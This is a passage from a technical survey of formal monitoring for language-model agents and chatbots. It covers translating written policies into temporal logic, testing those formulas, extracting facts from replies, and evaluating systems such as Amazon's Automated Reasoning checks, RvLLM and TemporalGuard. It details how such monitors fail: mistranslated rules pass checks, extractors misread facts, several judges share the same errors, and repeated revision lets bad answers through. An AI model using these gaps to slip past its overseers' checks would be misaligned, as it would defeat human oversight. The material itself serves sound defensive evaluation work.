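The effect was larger in the audit by Saha and colleagues. Two benchmarks contain instructions such as "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there." The reference formulas allow a visit to B before A, although "first" suggests otherwise. After the team removed the sentences on which the two readings differ, their system's score on one benchmark rose from 76% to 100%, and the score for ordinary prompting with five examples rose from 77% to 97%. A method trained on the benchmark can learn which reading the reference formulas use, which raises its score without making it better at translating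 an organisation's own policy.

Reference translations written by experts can also be doubtful. One aerospace requirement says that the system shall use an average of two sensor modules "unless" it switches to one module or the GPS signal returns. The reference translates "unless" as "until", so a flight on which both modules keep working and GPS never returns would violate the formula. "Weakly until" looks closer to the English, but a translator that chose it could be marked wrong. Brunello and colleagues report that parts of two popular first-order logic datasets, FOLIO and MALLS, contain enough ambiguous and incorrect references to substantially distort models' scores.

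### Recurring errors and what a parser catches

| Error | Example | Likely effect | Does a parser catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken grammar | A missing bracket | No monitor | Yes |
| Invented variable | A fact that is not on the supplied list | No reliable value to read | Yes, if it has the list |
| Merged variables | "Aggressive driving" for speeding, tailgating and ignoring lane markings | The formula no longer defines the offence | No |
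| Wrong scope | "(withdrawn → not offer) weakly until consented" | False approval | No |
| Reversed implication | "no special condition → override permitted" | False approval | No |
| Missing time bound | "Eventually" for "as quickly as conditions permit" | False approval | No |
| Omitted phrase | Only half of a rule about who may talk and who may listen | Usually false approval | No |
| Confused operators | "Until" for "weakly until" | False alarm | No |

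The reversed implication comes from the override requirement that the models in the August study handled badly. A typical answer, simplified, was "always (no special condition → override permitted)". When a special condition is active, the left side is false, so the formula is satisfied even if the system permits an override, which the requirement forbids. The correct formula is "always (override permitted → no special condition)". Newcomb and Ochoa advise checking every implication in a generated formula by hand.

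Omissions were the most common fault in that study, with 32 cases, followed by badly formed variables, with 29. Many omissions came from the requirement that only the person who started a call may talk while the others listen. The models often wrote a formula for only the speaker or only the listeners. Some also created separate variables for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" instead of putting "not" in front of the first, so the logic allowed both to be true at once.

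A fixed list of facts prevents most invented variables. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces written policies on agents, instructs its translator to use only the names supplied and to answer "Unsupported" if they can't express a rule. Ordinary code then rejects any clause that uses an unknown name or the wrong type of value. But the list has to be detailed enough. For the driving laws, Saha and colleagues had a model generate 352 facts, including "aggressive driving". The formula for that section was just "always not aggressive driving", which uses only permitted names but leaves the whole legal definition to whatever software supplies the fact. They found that gaps in the list were the main limitation of their translations, especially for distances, speeds and named places.

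Plain linear temporal logic represents time as a sequence of steps with no set duration, so the aerospace researchers left requirements such as "respond within 5 seconds" out of their test. The 88% result may therefore not apply to an organisation's rules that contain deadlines.

The parser caught 8.7% of the wrong formulas in Quansah and Bonnah's test. Spot caught another 19.7%, which were contradictions or always true. The remaining 71.6% passed both checks. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of these and found wrong scope in 41 and confused temporal operators in 28. A parser can catch an even smaller share of newer models' errors. Only two of the 137 faults that Newcomb and Ochoa recorded were syntax errors.

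A solver can find a few more errors by checking several formulas together, but it can still miss a mistranslation. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three requirements that conflict: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The system mistranslated the second as "always not request", meaning that nobody ever makes a request. The solver correctly reported a conflict, but the conflict it found was between this mistranslation and the requirement that some request will be made. Someone who read only the verdict would have thought the translation was right.

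## Testing whether a formula says what was meant

Parsers and solvers miss most mistranslations, so someone still has to check whether a formula matches what its authors meant. Tests can provide evidence of this but not proof, because a proof relates one formula to another and the authors' intent is not a formula. Developers can prove that a set of rules has some desirable property, as they did for the mental-health safety layer, but they have to write that property as a formula too, and that formula may itself be wrong. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) notes that existing translation methods concentrate on syntax and offer little help with checking meaning.

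Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, present the difficulty as a dilemma. An administrator who can supply a complete and unambiguous specification doesn't need a language model, because existing tools can compile it. If the specification is ambiguous, there is no right answer to compare the model's version with. This is a little too simple, because people can often judge a case they could not have written a rule for, and the most useful tests rely on this ability. A manager who has never thought about repeated fraud alerts may still know, on seeing a case with them, whether the refund should have gone out.

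### Six tests, cheapest first

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | A formula that no trace can satisfy | Any wrong formula that some trace satisfies |
| Contradiction between rules | Rules that no agent could obey together | Rules that are too weak |
| Vacuity | A rule whose condition never arises | A rule that applies to the wrong cases |
| Boundary cases shown to an expert | Wrong verdicts on those cases | Other cases, and events the formula has no name for |
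| Mutation | Gaps in the set of test cases | Errors unlike the alterations tried |
| Translation back into English | Changes of meaning that a reader notices | Errors that the English repeats or hides |

Suppose a shop requires that "after a fraud alert on a customer's account, the agent pays no refund until a member of staff clears the alert". The log records one event per step, which is an alert, a clearance or a refund. A translator writes:

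First version: always ((alert and refund) → once cleared)

This formula is satisfiable, since a log with one refund and no alert satisfies it. Satisfiability is worth checking because the check takes almost no effort and some rules fail it. Vatsa and colleagues analysed 587 Amazon cloud policies, consisting of 41 policies posted on user forums and altered copies of them. They found that 7% of the 587 (41 policies) allowed no requests.

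The solver checks all the shop's rules together for contradictions. Another rule might require the agent to pay for every accepted return within 24 hours. The first version of the formula forbids too little to conflict with this rule, but a correct version would conflict with it whenever staff took more than a day to clear an alert. Even with the correct version, the solver finds the conflict only if the check specifies that a return is accepted during a long alert. Otherwise it can satisfy both rules with a day on which nobody returns anything. For rules about continuous measurements, the computation is also hard, and *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) calls efficient consistency checking an important open problem.

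The first version fails the vacuity test. A rule holds vacuously when traces satisfy it only because its condition never arises. Here the condition is "alert and refund", but the log never records both at the same step, so the formula can never block a refund. The solver can detect this only if that fact about the log is included in its input. Otherwise, it would generate a step containing both events and report no problem.

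*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports a related mistake, the formula "(always red) until (not red)", which people wrote about a red light. The paper calls this formula unsatisfiable, but under the usual definition of "until", a light that is off at the first step satisfies it. A satisfiability check would therefore accept the formula, even though the "always red" part never has to hold.

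The shop's translator repairs the rule by looking back for the alert:

Second version: always ((refund and once alert) → once cleared)

The condition now arises whenever a refund follows an alert, so the formula is no longer vacuous. The next test is to show cases to the fraud manager. If staff can clear an account only while an alert is open, there are just seven possible histories of up to three events before the first refund, and software can list them all. Five of them are enough to show the problem:

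| Events before the refund | First version | Second version | Manager's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | allowed | allowed | allow |
| Alert | allowed | blocked | block |
| Alert, clearance | allowed | allowed | allow |
| Alert, clearance, alert | allowed | allowed | block |
| Alert, alert, clearance | allowed | allowed | depends on whether staff looked at both alerts |

In the fourth row, the second version lets an old clearance cover a new alert. A third version fixes this:

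Third version: always (refund → not ((not cleared) since alert))

The third version still allows the refund in the last row. No formula built from these three facts can match the manager's answer there, because "cleared" does not record which alert the staff member looked at. The shop has to either number its alerts or decide that one clearance covers them all.

Most rules have too many histories to list, so a solver can instead look for pairs of cases that differ in one detail but get different verdicts, such as refunds of $50.00 and $50.01. But it can build cases only from the events that the formula names. If the agent can also issue store credit, no generated case will show that the rule ignores it.

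Mutation tests the stored cases more than the formula. Software makes a small change to the formula and runs the cases again. If every verdict stays the same, the cases do not distinguish the two formulas. If the shop had kept only the first three rows of the table, changing the third version into the second would alter none of those verdicts. A solver would then search for a history on which the two versions differ, and could return the fourth row. Some changes do not affect the meaning, and a solver can discard these before anyone spends time on them. Of 546 altered policies that Vatsa and colleagues compared with their originals, 126 (23%) allowed exactly the same requests.

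The last test is to translate the formula back into English and ask the policy's owner to read it. Newcomb and Ochoa have the model link each part of its formula to a phrase in the requirement, and they also discuss a tool that draws formulas as timelines. An accurate translation of the second version would be "a refund after a fraud alert requires that staff have cleared an alert", but a hurried reader could easily approve it.

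Language models can also describe a formula fluently without following its logic. Vatsa and colleagues had models explain each cloud policy, rebuild it from the explanation alone, and then explain the rebuilt version. For the reasoning models, the two explanations were 91% to 96% similar, but the share of rebuilt policies that kept the original meaning ranged from 36% to 94%. The same models correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a particular request only 59% to 68% of the time, when guessing would score about 50%.

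### Round trips through English

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, check a formula with a second translation instead of a human reader. A model turns a rule into a formula, describes the formula in English, and translates that description into a new formula without seeing the original rule. An SMT solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent, and can return a case where they differ. If they are not equivalent, a model identifies the first step that changed the meaning, and the system repairs that step and redoes the later ones, for up to three rounds.

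The team tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. The models had to use a fixed vocabulary for each code.

| Code | Model | Formulas agree, no repair | After repair | After repair, with Claude finding the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 85% | 85% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61% | 83% | 91% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
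| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 79% | 95% |

GPT-5.2 gained less from its own diagnoses because they nearly always placed the fault in the first translation. This was mostly due to the prompt, which included an instruction to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When the team removed that instruction, the share of traffic diagnoses that placed the fault in the first translation fell from 84% to 9%.

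These percentages measure agreement between formulas rather than accuracy, because the solver compares the first formula with its retranslation and not with the original rule. If the first translation drops a condition, the English description will omit it too, and the second translation cannot restore it. The shop's second version would pass because an accurate description of it would translate back into the same formula. Repair can also raise agreement without changing the first formula. Claude placed the fault in a later step in 75% of its traffic diagnoses and 68% of its wildlife diagnoses.

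Even so, the round trip provides some evidence about the first formula, probably because a rule that is hard to translate tends to come out differently each time. In a separate check, a smaller language model compared each original rule with the English description of its formula. It labelled the two as unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the round trip had failed as when it had passed, but it still gave one of those labels to about 16% of the rules that had passed.

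One author then judged 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the solver's results. One of the 14 that had passed had a detail wrong, as did three of the 11 that had failed. The other eight were correct, so on this small sample a failed round trip is a reason to check a formula but not to reject it. None of the repair methods tested worked on 26 of the rules. These tended to contain exceptions, nested conditions, thresholds that depended on another value, or ideas missing from the vocabulary, all of which are common in safety policies. Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using any formula in a safety-critical system, even one that passed, unless an independent expert has reviewed it.

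### Accepting or withholding a translation

An organisation may want to know how many wrong formulas such a test will let through. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that either accepts a translation or withholds it, with a statistical bound on wrong acceptances. The system gives each translation a suspicion score based on two checks. In the first, one model describes the formula in English and another rates how well the description matches the original instruction. In the second, the translator repeats the translation five times, and the score rises if the resulting formulas differ in meaning.

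The system then needs a calibration set of instructions whose correct formulas are known. It chooses the most lenient score threshold that satisfies

(wrong translations accepted + 1) / (calibration examples + 1) ≤ risk budget

With 200 examples and an error limit of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong translations. The method, called conformal risk control, adds one to both counts, and 20/201 is just under 10%. It guarantees that on average no more than 10% of future instructions will lead to a formula that is both accepted and wrong.

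The 10% bound is a share of all instructions, including those whose translations the system withholds. On signal temporal logic, where GPT-5.2 mistranslated 48% of the instructions, the system accepted 35% of translations under this bound. Up to 29% of the accepted formulas (10 divided by 35) could therefore be wrong without exceeding it. On a language for robots' spatial tasks, where a specially trained translator mistranslated about 15% of the instructions, the system accepted 89%. On linear temporal logic, more than half of the translations were wrong, and the system withheld them all.

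Even when all the repeated translations into signal temporal logic agreed, 37.5% were marked wrong. Some of these may be defensible, because the benchmark gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions.

The guarantee assumes that future requirements resemble the calibration set, as if both were drawn at random from the same source. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Wang and colleagues calibrated the threshold on instructions of one difficulty level and applied it to instructions of another. The rate of wrong acceptances rose as high as 15.1%, above the 10% limit. A filter meant to reject unfamiliar instructions did not lower that rate, because the new instructions did not look unusual enough.

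For most organisations, the calibration set is also a practical obstacle. An error budget of 1% needs at least 99 requirements with known correct formulas, even if the threshold lets through no errors. An organisation with 40 rules has too few, and if it already had correct formulas for them, it would not need the translator. The method looks more useful for a company that translates a steady stream of similar instructions. A hospital that calibrated it on appointment rules could not rely on the bound for rules about drugs.

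### How well people review formulas

All these methods leave some formulas for a person to approve, and people are not very good at this. Greenman and colleagues tested 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had used linear temporal logic, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. When translating English into logic, the three groups got 47%, 28% and 47% of answers wrong. They did better translating logic into English, getting 23%, 15% and 24% wrong, which gives some support to having people read machine-written formulas.

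The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Without it, "refund → approved" applies only to the first step of the trace, so a monitor would not check any later refund. Readers had particular trouble with "until". Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who spoke aloud misread it as "weak until", which does not require the awaited event to happen.

Approving a formula is harder than paraphrasing it, because the reviewer has to consider every behaviour it allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people 30 cases each from a simple game of capture the flag. Each case had a map and a specification in signal temporal logic, and participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

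Participants tended to call specifications valid. When a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right, a mistake that leads to false approvals in a safety review. Participants preferred formulas written out in English, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy. The 13 who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

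*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether working through examples helps people review specifications. Each of 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%. The group that only read the specifications scored 62%. A second group, which had to draw example paths for a robot before answering, scored 66%, and a third, which also learned whether its paths met the specification, scored 67%. The differences were not statistically significant, and drawing paths roughly doubled the time taken. In the group that drew paths without feedback, 34% of the paths did not meet the specification they were supposed to illustrate.

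One participant described a better method: imagine that the robot wanted to get caught, then check whether the specification would stop it. The researchers suggest that software could find such edge cases and show them to reviewers. Siu and colleagues suggest asking reviewers which of several specifications is valid, to counter their habit of saying yes. Neither team tested its suggestion.

The evidence is better for showing people what a policy allows. PolicySummarizer, a tool built by Vatsa and colleagues, computes an exact pattern for all the files a cloud policy makes accessible. Such a pattern can run to thousands of characters, so a language model shortens it, and the tool measures how much the two patterns overlap. If the overlap is below a chosen threshold, the user sees the exact pattern. This safeguard matters because the shortened pattern had almost no overlap with the exact one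 for 27 of 546 Amazon policies.

The team tested the tool on 41 graduate students and software engineers. In one task, participants had to work out what a policy allowed when it contained one broad permission and several restrictive statements. In the other, they compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same access, so the correct answer was that nobody had gained or lost access.

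| Question | Correct from the policy text | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy allow? | 25 of 41 (61%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Give an example of access outside the reports folder | 29 of 41 (71%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| What access did the change add? | 18 of 41 (44%) | 39 of 41 (95%) |
| What access did the change remove? | 16 of 41 (39%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

Everyone answered the questions first from the policy text and then with the tool, so some of the gain may come from practice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised the last score to 28 or 29 at most. The study also used only two scenarios, and a solver could have answered the last two questions directly by proving the policies equivalent.

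These cloud policies do not depend on earlier events, so a list of accessible files describes them fully. A rule about the order of events needs a different summary, such as the fraud manager's table of histories and verdicts, which a reviewer can judge without reading formal logic.

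## Turning a model's text into facts the monitor can read

The fraud manager's formula uses alerts, clearances and refunds, which the shop's software already records as events. Many other requirements concern the content of a reply, so something has to turn the reply into facts before a monitor can check it. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, call this component a labelling function, which takes the conversation so far and returns the set of facts that hold. They prove that their monitor's verdicts are correct, assuming the labelling function never adds a false fact or misses a relevant one.

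### Why prose is difficult

An airline or a shop may need to know whether "the reply promises a refund" is true. Mistakes can be expensive. Alamdari and colleagues cite a 2024 case that held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot.

| Difficulty | Reply | Does it promise a refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "A refund isn't possible on this order" | No, although the word appears |
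| Hedging | "You should normally get your money back" | Arguable |
| Implication | "The $80 will be on your card by Friday" | Yes, without the word |
| Earlier turns | "Yes, that's right" | Yes, if the customer has just asked whether the $80 is coming back |
| Omission | "We can't take back the headphones" | Perhaps, if the customer asked which of three items the shop would not refund |

The policy owner can settle the hedged case by specifying in the fact's definition whether "should normally" counts as a promise. Omission is harder to handle because software can detect it only by comparing the reply with what a complete answer would have contained. The last reply mentions only the headphones, but the customer will conclude that the shop will refund the other two items. Similarly, if a patient lists five medicines and asks which ones to stop, a reply that names only one implies that the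 other four are fine to keep taking.

Even a plain statement can leave a fact incomplete. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025." The sentence does not specify which population it covers, which measure of unemployment it uses, or which revision of the statistics it relies on. Existing software can replace pronouns and other references so that a sentence makes sense by itself, but this does not supply the missing details. If an extractor records only "change = −10%", whoever reads the number has to choose the population, measure and revision.

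### Four ways to extract a fact

Exact matching searches for a fixed string. It is fast and predictable, and it suits order numbers or a legal warning that must appear word for word. A search for "refund" would wrongly flag the first row of the table as a promise and miss the promises in the third and fourth.

A coded vocabulary maps different names for the same thing to one code. With a drug vocabulary, "Advil" and "Nurofen" both become ibuprofen, so a rule about ibuprofen also covers brands the rule doesn't list. But "take Advil" and "don't take Advil" produce the same code, so a separate step has to detect the negation.

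A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to give each text a score. Someone has to choose the threshold above which the fact counts as true. Lowering it catches more real cases but also flags more texts by mistake. Each new fact also needs its own training examples.

To extract a fact from text, a general language model needs only an English definition of that fact. It can read the whole conversation and could in principle handle every row of the table, which is why most recent systems use one. But its answers can vary between runs, and a small model may not be able to do the task at all.

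An organisation can choose a different method for each fact. For a refund promise, a program could match the order number exactly, look up the amount in the shop's records, and ask a language model only whether the reply makes a promise.

### When the text does not settle a fact

Sometimes the conversation doesn't contain a fact that the rule depends on. Under the airline's stricter reading of its delay clause, the chatbot may promise a refund only if the delay was at least five hours and the passenger did not travel. Suppose nobody has mentioned whether the passenger took the flight. Promising a refund for a four-hour delay breaks the rule whether or not the passenger travelled, and a reply that promises no refund satisfies it. The missing fact matters only when the chatbot promises a refund for a delay of five hours or more.

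A monitor can try both values of an unknown fact and report "undetermined" only if the verdicts differ. This is safer than giving each fact a fixed default, because the safer default depends on the rule. A shop that sells alcohol should assume that a customer of unknown age is under 18, but the same assumption would give every such customer a child's discount.

If the verdict remains undetermined, the organisation has three main options:

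- **Block the reply.** This is the fail-closed choice, and it suits decisions where a wrong approval does serious harm.
- **Let it pass.** This suits rules about minor matters, provided that someone reviews a sample of the undetermined cases later.
- **Send it to a person.** This works only while there are enough people. If a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and 5% are undetermined, staff have 500 cases to read.

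A chatbot can also ask the customer, "Did you take the flight?" That may be the easiest way to obtain the fact, although the airline should check the answer against its boarding records before it pays.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), an example of the first option, describes a checker for agents' plans that treats data as untrusted unless it can establish in advance that the source is trusted. If a language model picks Bob's email address out of a set of messages, the address counts as untrusted, and a rule can stop the agent from emailing it.

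### How small errors add up

If each fact is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* facts are right is 0.98 to the power *n*. That is 94% for three facts and 72% for the 16 facts in the mental-health safety layer.

In practice errors tend to cluster, because one misread sentence can make several facts wrong. This raises the chance that a conversation has no errors. If the 16 facts were always wrong together, all of them would be right in 98% of conversations. If no two errors occurred in the same conversation, the figure would be 68%, slightly lower than if errors were independent.

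Clustered errors are harmful when an organisation relies on several models to check one another. Suppose three models each misread a fact 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together about eight times in a million. If they fail on the same sentences, all three could be wrong as often as 2% of the time, and comparing their matching answers would not reveal the error. Ambiguous sentences are a likely cause of these shared errors, as they are when repeated translations of a requirement agree on the wrong reading.

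An extraction error doesn't always change the verdict. If a reply makes no promise, it doesn't matter that the extractor misread the length of the delay. But an extractor can have high average accuracy and still be useless. If a fact is true in 1% of conversations, an extractor that always answers "false" is right 99% of the time but misses every conversation where the fact is true.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

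Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks service extracts facts with several models and gives a verdict only when the models agree. An and colleagues, who used it for their revision of the airline's refund policy, describe how it works.

The service first turns a policy document into a policy model. It splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each passage into variables and rules. Software then merges variables whose descriptions have similar meanings. Each variable has a type and an English description, such as "whether the admission day is in the low season", and the rules are formulas that an SMT solver can read. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. That is too many for most organisations to review closely, so the service also checks for contradictions and uses the solver to generate test cases for people to judge.

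When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange using the policy model's variables. Each translation consists of premises, which are the circumstances that the exchange takes as given, and a conclusion, which is what the answer claims. The solver checks whether the translations imply one another's claims, and by default all three must agree. The process takes 5 to 15 seconds on average and returns one of seven findings for each claim:

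| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation exceeds the size limit | An answer with hundreds of linked claims about employee benefits |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | "Can they take leave?", with no sign of who "they" are |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for the text | A question about cooking pasta |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy, or the policy contradicts itself | An employee who works negative hours |
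| Invalid | The policy and premises rule out the conclusion | Granting leave after three months when the policy requires a year |
| Valid | The policy and premises imply the conclusion | Granting leave after 18 months |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | Granting leave after two years, without mentioning a form that the policy also requires |

Only "valid" counts as an approval. The service tests for "impossible" before "valid". Contradictory premises imply every conclusion, so if it tested for "valid" first, it would approve any answer to a question with such premises.

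An and colleagues illustrate the service with a park's admission fees. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers no. The low-season ticket costs $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half of the resulting fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but anyone who uses credits gets only 25% off. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

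| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket after discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| What the visitor spends | $32.50 | $32.13 ($23.13 in cash and $9 for credits) |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor can get in by buying credits, so the chatbot was wrong. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated the chatbot's answer correct on the assumption that credits would not help if they reduced the discount. The service returned "satisfiable" and gave two scenarios, one where the visitor gets in and one where the visitor doesn't.

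By the same definition, a chatbot that answered just "yes" would also get "satisfiable", since a visitor who buys no credits cannot enter. To pass, the answer would have to mention the credits. A "satisfiable" finding doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one that leaves out a condition, which is one way a strict check can reject many good answers.

### What "99%" measures

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-answer pairs about policy documents, 377 with correct answers and 186 with bad ones. They made most of the bad answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition or reversing the conclusion. Nobody had revised the policy models. Each system judged every pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, 1,131 on correct answers and 558 on bad ones.

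| System | "Soundness" | Precision | Recall | Wrong approvals | Correct approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 10 | 169 |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 27 | 317 |
| Three LLM judges, all agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 30 | 366 |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 49 | 622 |

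Precision is the share of approvals that were correct, and recall is the share of good answers that the system approved. The team defines soundness as:

1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

The service's soundness is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would still score 67%, because two thirds of the answers were good. The score depends on the proportion of the chatbot's answers that are bad. The three judges approved 5.4% of the bad answers. If only one answer in ten were bad and they approved bad answers at the same rate, their soundness would be about 99.5%, above An and colleagues' target of 99%.

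On this benchmark, 42.4% of the service's verdicts were right, counting every verdict other than "valid" as a rejection, and about one approval in 18 was wrong. Amazon has advertised the service with the figure "up to 99%", which a customer could easily take to mean that 99% of its verdicts are right, or perhaps that 99% of the answers it approves are correct.

An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards a system for withholding approval, so they also report recall. They chose the measure because a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how likely any one of them is to end in a wrong approval. They defend the low recall by arguing that deferring an answer does less harm than wrongly approving one. Software can revise a deferred answer or pass it to an employee, but a customer may act on a false promise of an interest-free loan.

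The single judge with extended reasoning made 453 more correct approvals than the service, but also 39 more wrong ones. On this mix of answers, the service is therefore the better choice only if a wrong approval does more harm than about 12 unnecessary deferrals. That is plausible for a question about a loan, but less so for one about opening hours.

Revision can reduce the number of deferrals. When a language model used the service's feedback to rewrite rejected answers, the share of "valid" answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds on hand-refined policies from six businesses. The gain was smaller on the benchmark, from 10.5% to 19.2% in three rounds and 23.6% in ten. Within five rounds, revision fixed 83% of the "invalid" answers and 69% of the "satisfiable" ones, but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations and none of the "impossible" ones.

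The service itself counted these successes, and each new attempt gives a bad answer another chance to pass. When the three judges assessed the benchmark answers after ten rounds, they rejected roughly two fifths of those the service had approved. This may reflect the judges' strictness more than errors by the service, since they had also rejected two thirds of the good answers in the main test. The comparison is clearer for 14 questions that the documents do not answer, where no revision should have passed. The service approved one of the revised answers, and the three judges, working with their own feedback, approved nine.

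For ambiguous translations, An and colleagues found it more effective to change the policy model than the answer. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool that rewrites variable descriptions to make such translations less common. A companion tool changes the policy until it passes the customer's own tests. Because the policy has been fitted to those tests, the customer needs separate ones to judge the result.

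### Rules that experts write: RvLLM

Amazon's service generates its rules from a document. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, instead have experts write the rules and describe each fact in English. One of Singapore's railway regulations, for example, becomes:

InRailway(x) → not ChewGum(x)

A language model, called the perception agent, reads a text, lists the people and objects in it, and marks each fact about them as true, false or unknown. For example, the description of "InRailway(x)" is "a person x is in some part of railway premises". In one story, Alex is chewing gum on a train when a jolt throws the gum onto a stranger's shirt. Both people are on railway premises, and Alex broke the rule by chewing gum there. It is unclear from the story whether the stranger was also chewing gum, so that fact stays unknown.

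A fixed program then applies the rules to the facts and looks for contradictions. If the rules imply something new, RvLLM can turn it into a question for the model under test. Suppose the model has compared 15.2 with 15.12, and one rule is that multiplying both numbers by the same positive number keeps their order. RvLLM can then ask the model to compare 152 with 151.2. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong.

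Zhang and colleagues first tested RvLLM on 304 short stories, 280 of which contained a violation of the railway regulations. A researcher spent three days turning 31 of the 53 regulations into rules. The same model judged each story directly and served as the perception agent. The combined system reported a violation if either method found one.

| Model | Violations found, model alone | Violations found, with RvLLM | Safe stories cleared, model alone | Safe stories cleared, with RvLLM |
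|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 94% | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 81% | 96% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 87% | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 12% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

Because either method could raise the alarm, adding RvLLM could only increase the number of violations found and the number of false alarms. The gain in violations found is still notable, and it fits the idea that a model answers narrow questions about facts better than a broad question about compliance. Some of the gain may come from giving the model a second chance to notice a violation. The increase in the false alarm rate is hard to estimate from only 24 safe stories. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the extra false alarms to the perception agent.

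The other two experiments show how much depends on that agent. The smallest Qwen model failed to extract usable facts from any of 100 number comparisons. With the 14-billion-parameter version, RvLLM reported ten inconsistencies, but the model's original answer was right in seven of those cases. RvLLM missed one error by GPT-4.1 mini and three by GPT-4.1 nano, but none by the other models.

The last experiment changed only the perception agent and kept the rules and the text fixed. The team wrote three sets of rules for common mistakes in solving inequalities, then applied them to models' solutions to 40 school examination questions. The smallest Qwen model got 23 questions wrong, and the rules covered 15 of these errors. RvLLM found 12 of the 15 with DeepSeek-V3 as the perception agent and five with Qwen 2.5 32B. The rules did not cover the other eight errors, so RvLLM could not have found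 them with any perception agent.

### Rules about a whole conversation: TemporalGuard

RvLLM's rules have no operators for the order of events. TemporalGuard, which Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled presented in *Temporal Guardrails for LLM Conversations* (2026), adds them. Kekatos and colleagues describe the system as turning each message into true-or-false facts and checking them against past-time rules. A language model therefore only has to interpret each message, while a monitor tracks what has happened since.

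The shop's consent rule would suit such a system. Its past-time formula was "always (offer → not ((not consented) since withdrawn))". A customer might withdraw consent by writing "enough with the promotions, please" and give it again 20 messages later with "go on then, what's on sale?" Neither message contains the word "consent". If the extractor misses the withdrawal, the monitor will keep approving offers after the customer has refused them. If it detects the withdrawal but misses the renewed consent, the monitor will raise a false alarm at every later offer.

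The monitor is also more likely to make an error when it reads facts from many turns. If it reads three facts from each of 20 messages, and each fact independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 60 are right is about 30%. An error about a single reply may affect only that reply, but a rule that uses "since" or "once" can carry it forward to the end of the conversation.

The alternative is to give an LLM judge the whole log. Alamdari and colleagues compared LLM judges with their own system, TRAC, in which a language model labels events and a monitor applies temporal logic to the labels. They used logs of agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and carried out science experiments in simulated worlds. TRAC detected violations better than the LLM judges, and even with small models as labellers it matched or beat judges built on leading models. In controlled tests, models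 reasoned less accurately about the order of events when the events were further apart and when there were more rules and facts. Logs from simulated worlds probably describe events more plainly than customers do, so labelling should be harder in a real conversation.

Alamdari and colleagues also allow for labelling mistakes. One version of TRAC resets after it reports a violation, so a single wrong label does not leave a rule marked as broken for the rest of the log. A reset cannot recover a fact that the labeller missed, because the monitor then has nothing to report. TRAC also stores the text and facts behind each step towards its verdict, so someone investigating a disputed verdict can find the message that the labeller misread.

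## Checking tool calls and sequences of actions

Tool calls are easier to check than prose because they reach the monitor as structured data. To refund a customer, a shop's agent might write `refund(order=1182, amount=80, method="card_4471")`. Each argument has a name and a type, and the payment system uses those exact values to send the money. The monitor can therefore check the values directly, without a language model to interpret them.

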